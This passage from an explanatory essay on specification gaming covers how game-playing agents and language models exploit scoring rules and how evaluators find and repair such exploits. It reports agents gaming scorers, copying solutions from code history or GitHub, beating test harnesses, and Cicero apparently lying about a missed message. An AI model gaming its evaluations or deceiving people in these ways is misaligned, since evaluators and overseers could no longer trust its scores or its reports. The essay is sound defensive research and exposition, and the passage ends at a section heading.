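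It matters whether readers of a score know how the agent got it. Speedrunners accept a run that skips most of a game, but they reject a recording spliced together from several attempts because it misrepresents what the player did. It also matters whether the strategy still works once opponents know about it. Each evening, the makers of Libratus gave its human opponents a record of every hand the program had held that day, including hands that players would normally never see, and the humans still lost. Cicero's excuse, by contrast, became less effective if Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

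Ricksand borrows a related distinction from the philosophy of sport. A footballer who commits a deliberate foul expects the referee to see it and accepts the penalty, whereas a cheat hopes the referee will miss it. Letting Link die to save a walk is like the foul, because the game registers the death and applies its usual consequence. In another Zelda game, The Wind Waker, a player can let Link's health reach zero and pick up a healing item before the game registers his death, which Ricksand counts as cheating. Among trained agents, the one that died on purpose in Road Runner at first took the usual penalty for a registered death. The Minecraft agents' phantom crafting tables worked only because the reward function did not detect that nobody had made them.

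That comparison helps to classify a strategy, but accepting a penalty doesn't excuse a strategy if the penalty is too small. The Road Runner agent, for example, never learned to play Level 2.

### Does knowing the intent prevent exploitation?

Lenat seemed to attribute Eurisko's success to its ignorance of how people expect warships to behave. This ignorance led the program to solutions that he called "socially horrifying", such as sinking its own ships as soon as they were damaged. If this explanation is right, an agent that understood what people wanted would avoid such solutions.

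The behaviour of people at the same tournaments is a good reason to doubt this. The runner-up presumably knew what a space battle was supposed to look like and brought a fleet of armoured rocks anyway. In his draft, Housman complains about players who used robots to get round the limit on pilots. Others bought a single battery with many weapons only because the rules let a lone battery lose strength gradually instead of all at once. Lenat, who by his own estimate supplied most of the judgement, recognised the loopholes and kept them.

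Speedrunners need to know a designer's intent in order to subvert it. Hemmingsen doubts that a designer could please them by planting glitches on purpose, because finding those would just mean doing what the designer planned. An agent can know what somebody wants without wanting it too.

It can also behave like a cheat without having either. Eurisko kept a score, called Worth, for each of its rules. During one run, Lenat noticed a new rule whose Worth kept rising. The rule only searched for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Johnson writes that the rule "had learned how to cheat", but nothing in it represented what credit was for. Eurisko rewarded rules that seemed to have created valuable things, and this one got the reward without creating any. The CoastRunners agent was in a similar position, since nothing in its reward indicated that it was in a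 race.

Language models are different because many of them can say what a game's makers wanted. Ignorance is therefore a less likely explanation when such a model cheats, but its motive is still hard to establish. Cicero's apology, for example, looks like a calculated lie to cover up a betrayal. Zijlstra suspects that the program may have just produced the usual sentence for the situation, with no plan to deceive, because people in the conversations it learned from often said they had missed a message after being silent for a while. The transcript and the effect on the other player would be the same in both cases.

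An evaluator can at least test whether an agent can state the designers' intent, and whether including that intent in the instructions changes how the agent plays. One way is to describe the game to the agent in a separate conversation and ask what the designers would count as cheating. The agent then plays many games with only the aim in its instructions, and many more with an added request to play as the designers intended. Afterwards, the evaluator shows the agent a record of its play and asks whether it was acceptable.

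If the model can't identify the cheating in the first conversation, the exploit may come from ignorance, and a clearer description might fix it. If it identifies the cheating but stops only when somebody asks it to, it may have assumed cheating was allowed because nobody had said otherwise. If it identifies the cheating and cheats even when asked not to, knowing the intent wasn't enough to prevent the exploit.

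Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model cheats in 40 of 100 games without the request and in 10 of 100 with it. The request prevented about three-quarters of the cheating. We can't tell from the ten games in which it still cheated whether the model ignored the request, misjudged what it covered, or lost track of it during a long game. Its answers in the first conversation don't help much either, because a model can describe the intent when asked without using that description to choose its moves.

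Asking the model for its reasons afterwards is worth doing, but its answer is one more piece of behaviour to explain.

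## Searching for exploits before trusting a score

Someone has to find an exploit before anyone can judge it or question a model about it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give a principle for deciding how widely to look: "every available action that can improve the score belongs to the effective task". In CoastRunners, the effective task included circling in the lagoon, regardless of what OpenAI thought it was testing. For a language model with access to a computer's files, the effective task may include reading the answers.

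Shao and colleagues call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent can't earn the score without the ability that the score is supposed to measure. They audited 2,385 recorded attempts at 15 benchmarks, mostly of software and research work. For each attempt they asked whether the set-up offered a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. When they also had a score for the same task without the shortcut, they calculated what they call the Mislead gap:

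G = score with the shortcut − score without it

They could do this in five cases, and the gap ran from 0.447 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. These cases were chosen because a comparison existed, so they can't show how large the gap usually is.

One of the audited tasks was to build the smallest neural network that could judge positions in Connect-3. The task's designers had left the correct answers where the submitted program could read them. There is no evidence that the agent read them, but Shao and colleagues still count this as a fault in the task. That seems right, since another agent may be more willing to cheat or better at finding the answers.

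A search for such gaps can go in this order:

1. Watch whole episodes, from several stages of training.
2. Plot the score against a second measure of progress.
3. Inspect the highest-scoring runs, and any large group of runs with the same score.
4. Train an agent to find exploits.
5. Patch what it finds, and search again.

The first three steps need only recordings and somebody's time, so there is little excuse for skipping them.

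### Watching, plotting and inspecting

The score rises during training whether a boat is learning to race or to drive in circles, so a learning curve can't distinguish the two. The hide-and-seek agents that took a wall away also had an excellent win rate. Reviewers have to watch whole episodes because some exploits appear only at the end, such as the Tetris program pausing the game.

The second measure should be something people care about but the agent isn't rewarded for. In a boat race, it could be the share of races finished. In an invented example, an agent averages 300, 700, 900 and 1,400 points at four training checkpoints, and finishes 20, 60, 25 and 0 percent of its races. The score rises each time, but the finishing rate falls after the second checkpoint, so researchers should start with the recordings from the second and third.

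A measure that the agent can already optimise is a poor choice. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on tests it can't. Weak and strong models both came close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores didn't distinguish them. The weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a routine in *Avalon-M1* that an evaluator could copy for the third step. While training teams of language-model agents in 147 environments, they audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. In each environment, they took the three highest-scoring sessions, rebuilt what the agents had submitted and checked what it did. In a task to write graphics software, each of the top three sessions earned most of its score with a program that always reported failure, because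 failure was the right answer in 93 percent of the visible test cases of one kind. The top three scored 0.71 to 0.76, and the best honest program scored 0.37.

Checking only the top scores would miss exploits that score moderately well, so Zarov and colleagues also looked for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. In a task to write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), 53 of 225 sessions ended on 28.74, three-quarters of the best honest score. A program that prints "error" for every input gets that same score.

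They recommend scoring such trivial strategies on purpose, including doing nothing, much as Bellemare and colleagues did for Atari games. An evaluator can run the test in minutes, before training anything.

### Training agents to test games

Some game studios now train reinforcement learning agents to look for exploits. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at Electronic Arts compared such an agent with the scripted agents that studios commonly use. A scripted agent takes the shortest path on a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces prepared in advance. It never tries to walk through a wall, because the mesh has no path there.

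The researchers built a small test level in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops a player. The learning agent had the controls of an ordinary gamepad and no navigation mesh. It earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. It soon learned to walk through the wall, while a scripted agent kept going round it. A second level contained five spots where a player would get stuck. The researchers found all five by marking where the agents' episodes timed out.

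Bergdahl and colleagues argue that an agent's ignorance of how people are meant to play is useful for this kind of testing. Their system was also fast, performing about 30,000 actions a second, which they compare to 3,000 people performing ten each. But they planted these faults themselves, in levels made for the purpose, so the results don't show how many faults such an agent would find in a finished game. They recommend using learning agents alongside scripts, not in place of them.

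An agent's reward limits what it finds. The hole in the wall was on the way to the goal, so the agent gained reward by using it. It would have lost reward by going through a hole that led away from the goal, and once fully trained it would have had no reason to go near one. Early in training the agents spread fairly evenly over the map, but by the end they kept to a nearly optimal route. Recordings from early training are worth keeping because they show parts of the game that the finished agent no longer visits.

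*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) also argues that agents trained to win may not be the best ones for finding bugs. Some testers reward exploration as well. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a system that balances progress through a game with exploring it. Wuji found three new bugs in two commercial games, and the developers confirmed them. But auditing a score is slightly different from looking for bugs in general, because a score-maximising agent should find an exploit that raises the score, unless it settles on another exploit first.

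### How EA forced new discoveries in NHL 26

That proviso mattered in EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers look for overly easy ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie, and they have to look again whenever the game changes. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tried to hand part of this work to learning agents in a development version of the game.

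Their agent controlled one forward against the goalie. It used some of the buttons and sticks on a normal controller, could act only once every five frames, and had its stick movements smoothed, so that a person could reproduce whatever it found. It earned reward for scoring goals, plus some shaping reward for moving the puck closer to the goal and taking promising shots.

The researchers first trained 20 agents separately, each from a different random start. Nine learned a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven learned a backhand from the right, so two runs could have been enough to find both tricks. To find a third this way, a developer would have to fix the goalie's response to the first two and train again.

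The researchers changed the reward instead:

1. Train an agent with the ordinary reward until it scores on 90 percent of attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record its most common type of shot and the average position it shot from.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10 percent of attempts.
4. Train a new agent from scratch. It earns nothing for a strategy that uses the same type of shot as one on the list, from within 2 metres of the same place.
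5. Repeat from step 2.

A backhand from a listed snapshot position still counts as new, and so does a snapshot taken 3 metres from that position. The EA development team suggested the 2-metre rule, and a tester can change it without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Each agent's reward stays fixed while it trains, which makes the method more stable than ones whose measure of novelty changes during training.

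In two separate searches, the first ten rounds found both of the original tricks and eight more. One search ran for 30 rounds over 48 hours and kept 19 strategies. The researchers stopped there because only three of the 19 came from the last eleven rounds. When they showed the results of their first search to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in hours of manual play. The exploits still worked because the version of the game predated any fixes.

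Those six are good evidence that the method finds things testers care about. Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many exploits the human testers had found, so we can't tell how many of those the agents missed. A person still has to decide which strategies are exploits and which are good hockey.

The description of a strategy also had gaps. One agent shot from two different places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots came from outside the 2-metre circle around the average position, so later agents could still earn reward for shots like these. Other agents scored without shooting, and the researchers' program at first missed these goals because it only recorded goals that followed a shot.

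The same idea would work on a boat race. After the first agent finds the lagoon, the builder would remove the points for targets there and train another agent to see where else it can score.

### Patching and searching again

If EA improves the goalie and a repeat of the search doesn't find the old backhand, the weakness may still be there. The two searches in NHL 26 gave different results even though the game hadn't changed, and each found a strategy in its eighth round that the other never found. Running the old agent against the new goalie doesn't settle the question either, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail while the weakness remains. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that a tester has to imitate the old trick by hand.

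Fixing one exploit can also lead agents to another. Zarov and colleagues found that agents were copying solutions to programming tasks from the record of later changes to the code. After the researchers removed that record, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit fetched the solution from the website GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

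It helps to alternate between attacking a scorer and repairing it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack a task's scorer and another repair it. They checked that honest solutions still passed, then sent the attacker back to the repaired version. They used a fairly weak model for this and tested the repaired scorers with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, which could read the scorers' code. On 102 command-line tasks, Opus 5 at first cheated successfully in 99.3 percent of attempts. Moving the scorer out of the agent's reach lowered this only to 96.1 percent, and the alternating search lowered it to 63.1 percent.

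For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and made one repair to cover them all. That left the attack success rate at 83.3 percent. Without the checks on honest solutions, the rate fell to 72.5 percent, but more honest work failed too. Alternating between attacks and repairs was clearly better, but the scorer was still hardly safe, since a well-informed attacker beat it in most attempts. The repaired tasks held up much better against attackers who couldn't see the code and had no hints, whose success rate fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

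A search for exploits can miss some even when it is repeated until it finds none. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of language models ran a "hack agent" on their training environments and fixed what it found, repeating this for several rounds until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment. Throughout the training that followed, their audits still confirmed exploits in under 2 percent of attempts. The developers also cancelled the reward for every confirmed exploit, so an agent that kept those rewards might well have cheated more often.

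### The chance of missing an exploit

Some arithmetic shows why a clean inspection is weak evidence. Suppose an exploit appears in 1 of every 200 episodes and an evaluator watches 50. Each episode has a 0.995 chance of not showing it, so the chance that none of the 50 does is

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The evaluator will miss the exploit 78 percent of the time. Watching 200 episodes still misses it 37 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the number of episodes n has to satisfy

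1 − 0.995ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

which means 598 episodes. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the rate, which here gives 600. In the other direction, 50 clean episodes rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only exploits that appear in more than about 6 percent of episodes.

The calculation assumes that each episode has the same 1 in 200 chance, independent of the others. This is reasonable for one finished agent that plays repeatedly from random starts. Training breaks the assumption in two ways.

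Episodes by the same agent share a policy, so they are not independent samples. If 1 trained agent in 200 uses the exploit every time and the others never do, an evaluator who watches a single agent will miss the exploit 99.5 percent of the time, whether they watch one episode or 50. Watching one episode from each of 50 agents lowers the chance of missing it to 78 percent. But separately trained agents may not be a varied sample either. The 20 hockey players had only two tricks between them.

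Training also changes how often an agent uses an exploit. An agent that tries an exploit once in every 200 episodes will try it about 50 times in 10,000 episodes of training, even if its behavior stays the same. But if the exploit raises the score, each success makes the agent more likely to repeat it, and the exploit may end up in nearly every episode. An evaluator who watched 50 clean episodes in the first week therefore can't assume that the agent still behaves that way.

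Watching more episodes at random is an inefficient way to find exploits. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that random sampling can miss failures entirely, and proposes using related agents that fail more often to learn where to look. In tests on simulated driving and a simulated walking figure, this method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random sampling. A game evaluator could similarly start episodes in places where earlier or weaker agents behaved oddly.

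Planting known faults in a game is a direct way to measure how well a search finds them. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026), at the studio Riot Games, put 48 faults into the quests of an unpublished role-playing game and had language models play it and report problems. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31, or 65 percent. Astra also found 11 faults that nobody had planted. If those were as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 17 unplanted faults in all, and about six remain. This is a rough guess, and the faults were mostly broken quests rather than ways to gain points. Still, a search is more useful when its miss rate is known, and here it was about a third.

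### When agents become more capable

A more capable agent may find exploits that an evaluator's current agents missed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of what happens when one does. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing River Raid. Each proxy differed slightly from what they called the true reward. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on both rewards, while varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

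In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those, it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In their clearest example, a car joins a busy road from a ramp. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks slowed the traffic a little to let the car in, but those with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

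An example with invented numbers shows why that helps. Eleven cars have 2 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp joins, all eleven drive at 20 metres a second and take 100 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten drive at 24 metres a second, and the average speed rises to 21.8 even with one car at zero. The ten arrive after 83 seconds, but the eleventh is still waiting when the simulation stops at 600 seconds, so the average journey takes at least 130 seconds.

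An evaluator who tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including ones where the true reward fell, so checking that the two usually agree would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their choices with those of a trusted agent. Every detector performed close to chance on at least one of five tests.

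Average results can hide an exploit, as they did in River Raid. The proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the real game score, so Pan and colleagues counted the proxy as harmless. Yet some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, and they collected the survival reward without flying anywhere.

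Later studies, mostly of language models, give mixed evidence on whether more capable agents cheat more. The stronger models in *SpecBench* had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, though none closed the gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less reward hacking in larger models, but its 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent with the better of two reward designs. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in its environment appeared only above a certain model size, much like Pan's sudden drops.

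These results may be less contradictory than they look. On Pan's road, merging never scores better than leaving the car on the ramp, however skilled the agent, so a better agent gets closer to the bad solution. A coding agent, by contrast, can pass the visible tests by writing a program that works, and a stronger model is better able to write one. Farming shields in StarCraft differed from phantom crafting in Minecraft in the same way.

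An evaluator can compare an exploit with honest play only after somebody has found the exploit. For exploits that nobody has found yet, Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the task, agent, harness or scorer changes. Under that recommendation, a new model requires another search even if the game and its scoring rule stay the same.

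## Repairing a scoring rule

When a search turns up an exploit, the builder can change the reward, the environment, the ending conditions or the measure that the evaluator reports. The class of the exploit usually suggests where to start:

| What changes | Example | Classes it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | Pay for progress instead of targets | Repeated reward, partial credit, false detection | New prices can create new exploits |
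| The environment | Fence off the lagoon, or move the scorer to another machine | Missing constraint, interference with the scorer | Results are no longer comparable with those from the original game |
| The ending conditions | Restart a dead player at the point of death | Ending and clock effects | Honest players get a different game too |
| The evaluation measure | Report races finished beside points | Any class, once training is over | The agent behaves as before |

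Changes to the reward need the most explanation, and one of them comes with a proof.

### Paying for progress

In the toy race, circling beat racing because every pass through the loop earned 30 points and the boat never had to give them back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to guide an agent without this risk. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

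F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. An agent gains by moving somewhere more promising, and pays the same amount back if it returns.

Over n steps, with each extra reward discounted like any other, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If a boat goes round a loop and ends where it began, sₙ = s₀. With γ at 1, the boat earns Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0 for the loop.

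The same sum shows why the best policy stays the best. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end. The extra reward for a whole episode then comes to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their order can't change. (If play never ends and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards nothing, provided the potentials have a limit, and the result is the same.)

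In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the proof state by state. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. With the extra reward, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. Φ(s) is also subtracted from the value of every other policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

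In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves left or right along a row of four places. Each move loses 1 point, and the last step to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right, a move right followed by a move left earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat the pair forever. If the designer instead gives the places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in potential to each move's score, the move left loses an extra 3 points, and the pair loses 2 points, as it did originally. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

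In the toy race, the builder could drop the points for targets, keep the 100 points for finishing, and set Φ to 100 times the fraction of the lap completed. The totals below assume no discounting. The last row shows a different repair, which awards points for each target only the first time.

| Rule | Racing, 60 seconds | Circling, 60 seconds | Circling, 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 360 | 720 |
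| Original plus progress shaping | 200 | 360 | 720 |
| Finish plus progress shaping, no target points | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish plus each target once | 200 | 30 | 30 |

Under the third rule, a racing boat earns 100 points gradually as it goes round the course. On the last step it gets 100 points for finishing and loses 100 points of potential, so the designer has in effect awarded the prize in instalments. If a boat is circling 40 percent of the way round when time runs out, it loses its 40 points and ends with nothing.

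### What the shaping theorem leaves alone

Progress shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is to drive in circles, which is the method's main limit (second row of the table). It is a safe way to add guidance to a rule whose goal is already right. To repair the toy race, the builder also had to remove the points for targets.

Shaping doesn't correct a faulty program. If the game counts a boat that reverses over the starting line as having finished, reversing is the quickest way to earn 100 points, with or without shaping. The repaired race still doesn't reward speed. A boat that circles for the first minute of a two-minute episode and races during the second scores 100, the same as one that races immediately. Subtracting 1 point per second would give them −20 and 40 respectively, but that changes the goal, so the designer has to decide whether rewarding speed is worth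 that change.

The theorem also concerns the best policy, which an agent may take a very long time to find. If the potential on a winding river is the straight-line distance to the finish, the boat will at first head for the nearest bank and push against it. The ideal potential is the best return available from each state, because an agent could then play perfectly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate.

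Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in the game at hand. Berner and colleagues' long list of rewards for Dota 2 wasn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and the agents still beat the world champions. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping that also lacks this guarantee. Builders who do the same need to check for loops themselves.

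### Paying once

A milestone is a reward that the agent can collect only once per episode, as in the last row of the table. It is a suitable fix when an agent exploits a scoring rule by collecting the same reward repeatedly. It is also easier to write than a potential because the designer doesn't have to assign a value to every position on the course.

The agent loses some guidance in exchange. Suppose a boat has hit six targets when a collision throws it back to the start. With milestones, it earns nothing until it reaches the seventh target. With a potential, it loses 60 points in the collision and earns them back on the way. The agent also needs to know which milestones it has already collected, or two identical screens will lead to different rewards for no reason it can detect. The program, in turn, has to recognise a milestone it has already rewarded. The Pokémon Red agent's reward for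 new screens was supposed to work this way, but moving flowers kept producing screens that counted as new.

The theorem doesn't cover milestones if the agent keeps the points without reaching the goal. Suppose each of the ten targets is worth 30 points and finishing is worth 100. A boat that hits only six targets on its way to the finish earns 280, but it would earn 300 by going back for the other four and running out of time. To keep partial credit from outweighing the goal, the builder has to compare the totals an agent can earn with and without finishing. Milestones are safer for reporting results, which is roughly how the BALROG benchmark rates progress in NetHack.

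A builder can also turn milestones into a potential. Klassen describes a grid where an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, with the potential

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10. The agent can't put a flag back, so it gets the 10 points for each flag only once. The theorem still applies because the state includes the flags collected so far.

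### A small track for testing repairs

A builder can test a repair in a tiny environment before training an agent on a full game. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the CoastRunners problem to a boat on a ring of squares. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A second measure, which the agent never sees, is the boat's clockwise motion round the track minus its anticlockwise motion.

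A boat that repeatedly steps off an arrow tile and back on earns 3 points every two steps, the same as it would earn by sailing round the track. So the reward gives it no incentive to race rather than go back and forth. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of learning agent for a million steps, with 20 random starts for each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both kinds went back and forth and earned high rewards.

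They remark that this reward is not potential-based. A potential that depended only on the boat's position would give nothing for dithering, but it would also give nothing for a lap, which ends where it began. The reward for laps has to come from the goal itself. One repair is to subtract 3 points whenever the boat backs out of an arrow tile. Dithering then earns 0, while each lap still earns 3 points per tile. This works because the designer wants laps, not because of the shaping theorem.

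The track is useful because it has a hidden measure. If the boat's reward and its laps rise together under the new rule, the repair has passed a minimal test. If only the reward rises, the repair will probably fail in a larger game too. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the track is only a ring of squares, without a lagoon or physics. Leike and colleagues say of their whole collection that such tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

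### Changing the game, the ending or the measure

A fence across the lagoon would have left the reward unchanged, so the CoastRunners agent might circle again on the next track with reappearing targets. Changing the game makes more sense when the flaw is in the game rather than the reward, as when the hide-and-seek agents carried a wall away. Scores from the changed game aren't comparable with older scores or human records, so the evaluator should give the new version its own name.

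The scoring of a game's ending is easy to get wrong because it looks like a technicality. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the ends of episodes from their agents and used a small penalty instead. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, but their agents never learned to do this because the extra time to shoot enemies was worth more than the penalty for the game ending. A larger penalty might have helped, as might restoring the endings, so that an agent that drowned would lose all its later points.

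Sometimes the easiest repair is to change what is reported and leave training alone. OpenAI, for example, could have published the share of races its boat finished. Speedrunners do something similar when they give a disruptive trick its own category. Reporting the finish rate corrects readers' conclusions, but the boat keeps circling. If the builder later trains on the finish rate, it becomes a proxy too, and the builder has to check it for exploits.

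### Learning the reward from people

Some goals are hard to write as a list of rewards and penalties. Sony's designers wanted sportsmanlike driving but had to settle for penalties on contact. An alternative is to have people judge examples of play and train a network, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The agent then trains with those predictions as its reward. In their 2018 paper on this approach, Leike and colleagues argue that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, so people could train agents to do things people can't do themselves.

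Ibarz and colleagues tried it on nine Atari games. An annotator watches two clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each clip a total, R₁ or R₂, and the training fits these totals to the choices by assuming that

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals differ by 1, the annotator should choose the higher one about 73 percent of the time. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. In most runs the "annotator" was a program that used the real game score, so the researchers could check the reward model against that score.

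The agents beat pure imitation of the expert in most of the games. Compared with a similar agent trained on the real score, they did better in Pong and Private Eye but much worse in Seaquest (500 points against 12,400) and Hero (35,000 against 106,000). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the annotators judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

Human annotators mostly did no better than the program, and sometimes worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, people marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. A learned reward still contains somebody's judgements about good play, but they are harder to find because nobody has written them down,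 so the seven questions for reading a list of point values can't be applied.

### Stuck at the top of the ladder

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward gave the agent points for being at the top of the ladder, close to success, so it stayed there indefinitely.

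Marklund and colleagues call this a confusion of means and ends, and use a three-state example to show that even a little of it can do great damage. An agent waits in a common state, where it earns 0 points. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns M points before returning to the common state. If ε is 0.01 and M is 20, a full trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the learned reward adds 1 point at the stepping stone instead of subtracting 1. A full trip then earns 21 points under the learned reward, or about 0.21 a step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 a step. The agent therefore stays there forever, losing 1 point a step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

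The trouble arises because the environment makes it hard to revisit the goal but easy to revisit a stepping stone with little value of its own. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this example and say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too restrictive for real cases.

They attribute the confusion to people, who tend to choose clips that look promising as well as clips where something good happens. That may be common, but it probably doesn't explain the ladder, because the frozen reward models seem to have come from the runs with the program as annotator, and the program compared clips only by points. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the confusion to poor timing instead. A clip in which the agent takes the key also shows the approach to the key, and a few thousand comparisons aren't enough for the model to learn which moment earned the points.

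The ladder agent got reward for being near success. Potential-based shaping, with γ = 1, would have rewarded it for getting nearer and given it nothing for standing still. A builder could therefore use a learned estimate of how promising a state is as the potential Φ, and take the goal from a more reliable source, such as the game's own signal that the agent has the key.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only when the reward model was frozen. When annotators kept judging new clips during training, they could mark down an exploit once it became common, although the score sometimes dipped temporarily first. Online feedback can therefore catch exploits as they emerge, but it requires people to keep reviewing clips.

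### Reading a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, keep the handwritten reward but have the agent treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated reward | intent) ∝ exp(β × value, under that intent, of the behaviour the reward produces there)

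β represents how competent the agent assumes the designer is. The agent works backwards from the stated reward to a range of possible intentions. If two intentions would lead to the same behaviour in the designer's environment, the agent can't tell from the stated reward which one the designer had. The agent then picks the plan with the best worst case across the range.

Suppose a designer wrote the toy race's scoring rule for a course where targets never reappear. The designer may value the targets themselves, or may value only finishing, at 200 points. A full lap of that course is worth 200 either way. Now the boat has 60 seconds on the course with the loop. Racing is still worth 200 in both cases, while circling is worth 360 if the targets matter and 0 if only finishing does. A cautious agent compares the worst cases, 200 for racing and 0 for circling, and races.

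Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small maps with grass, dirt and a target, then added lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. An agent that took the reward literally would drive through it. The cautious agent reliably avoided the lava when the map labelled each kind of ground, but did less well when it depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

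The drawback is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the agent would avoid. A Go program that avoided the unfamiliar in this way might never have played move 37. The method also works only if the true intention is among those it considers, and their version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

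It might not have helped in CoastRunners, because OpenAI trained its agent in the full game, including the lagoon. If the agent assumed the designer had that environment in mind, it would infer that people probably wanted it to circle. Somebody would have to supply the course as the designer imagined it, without the lagoon, and check that it really differed from the full game.

### How far any proxy can be safe

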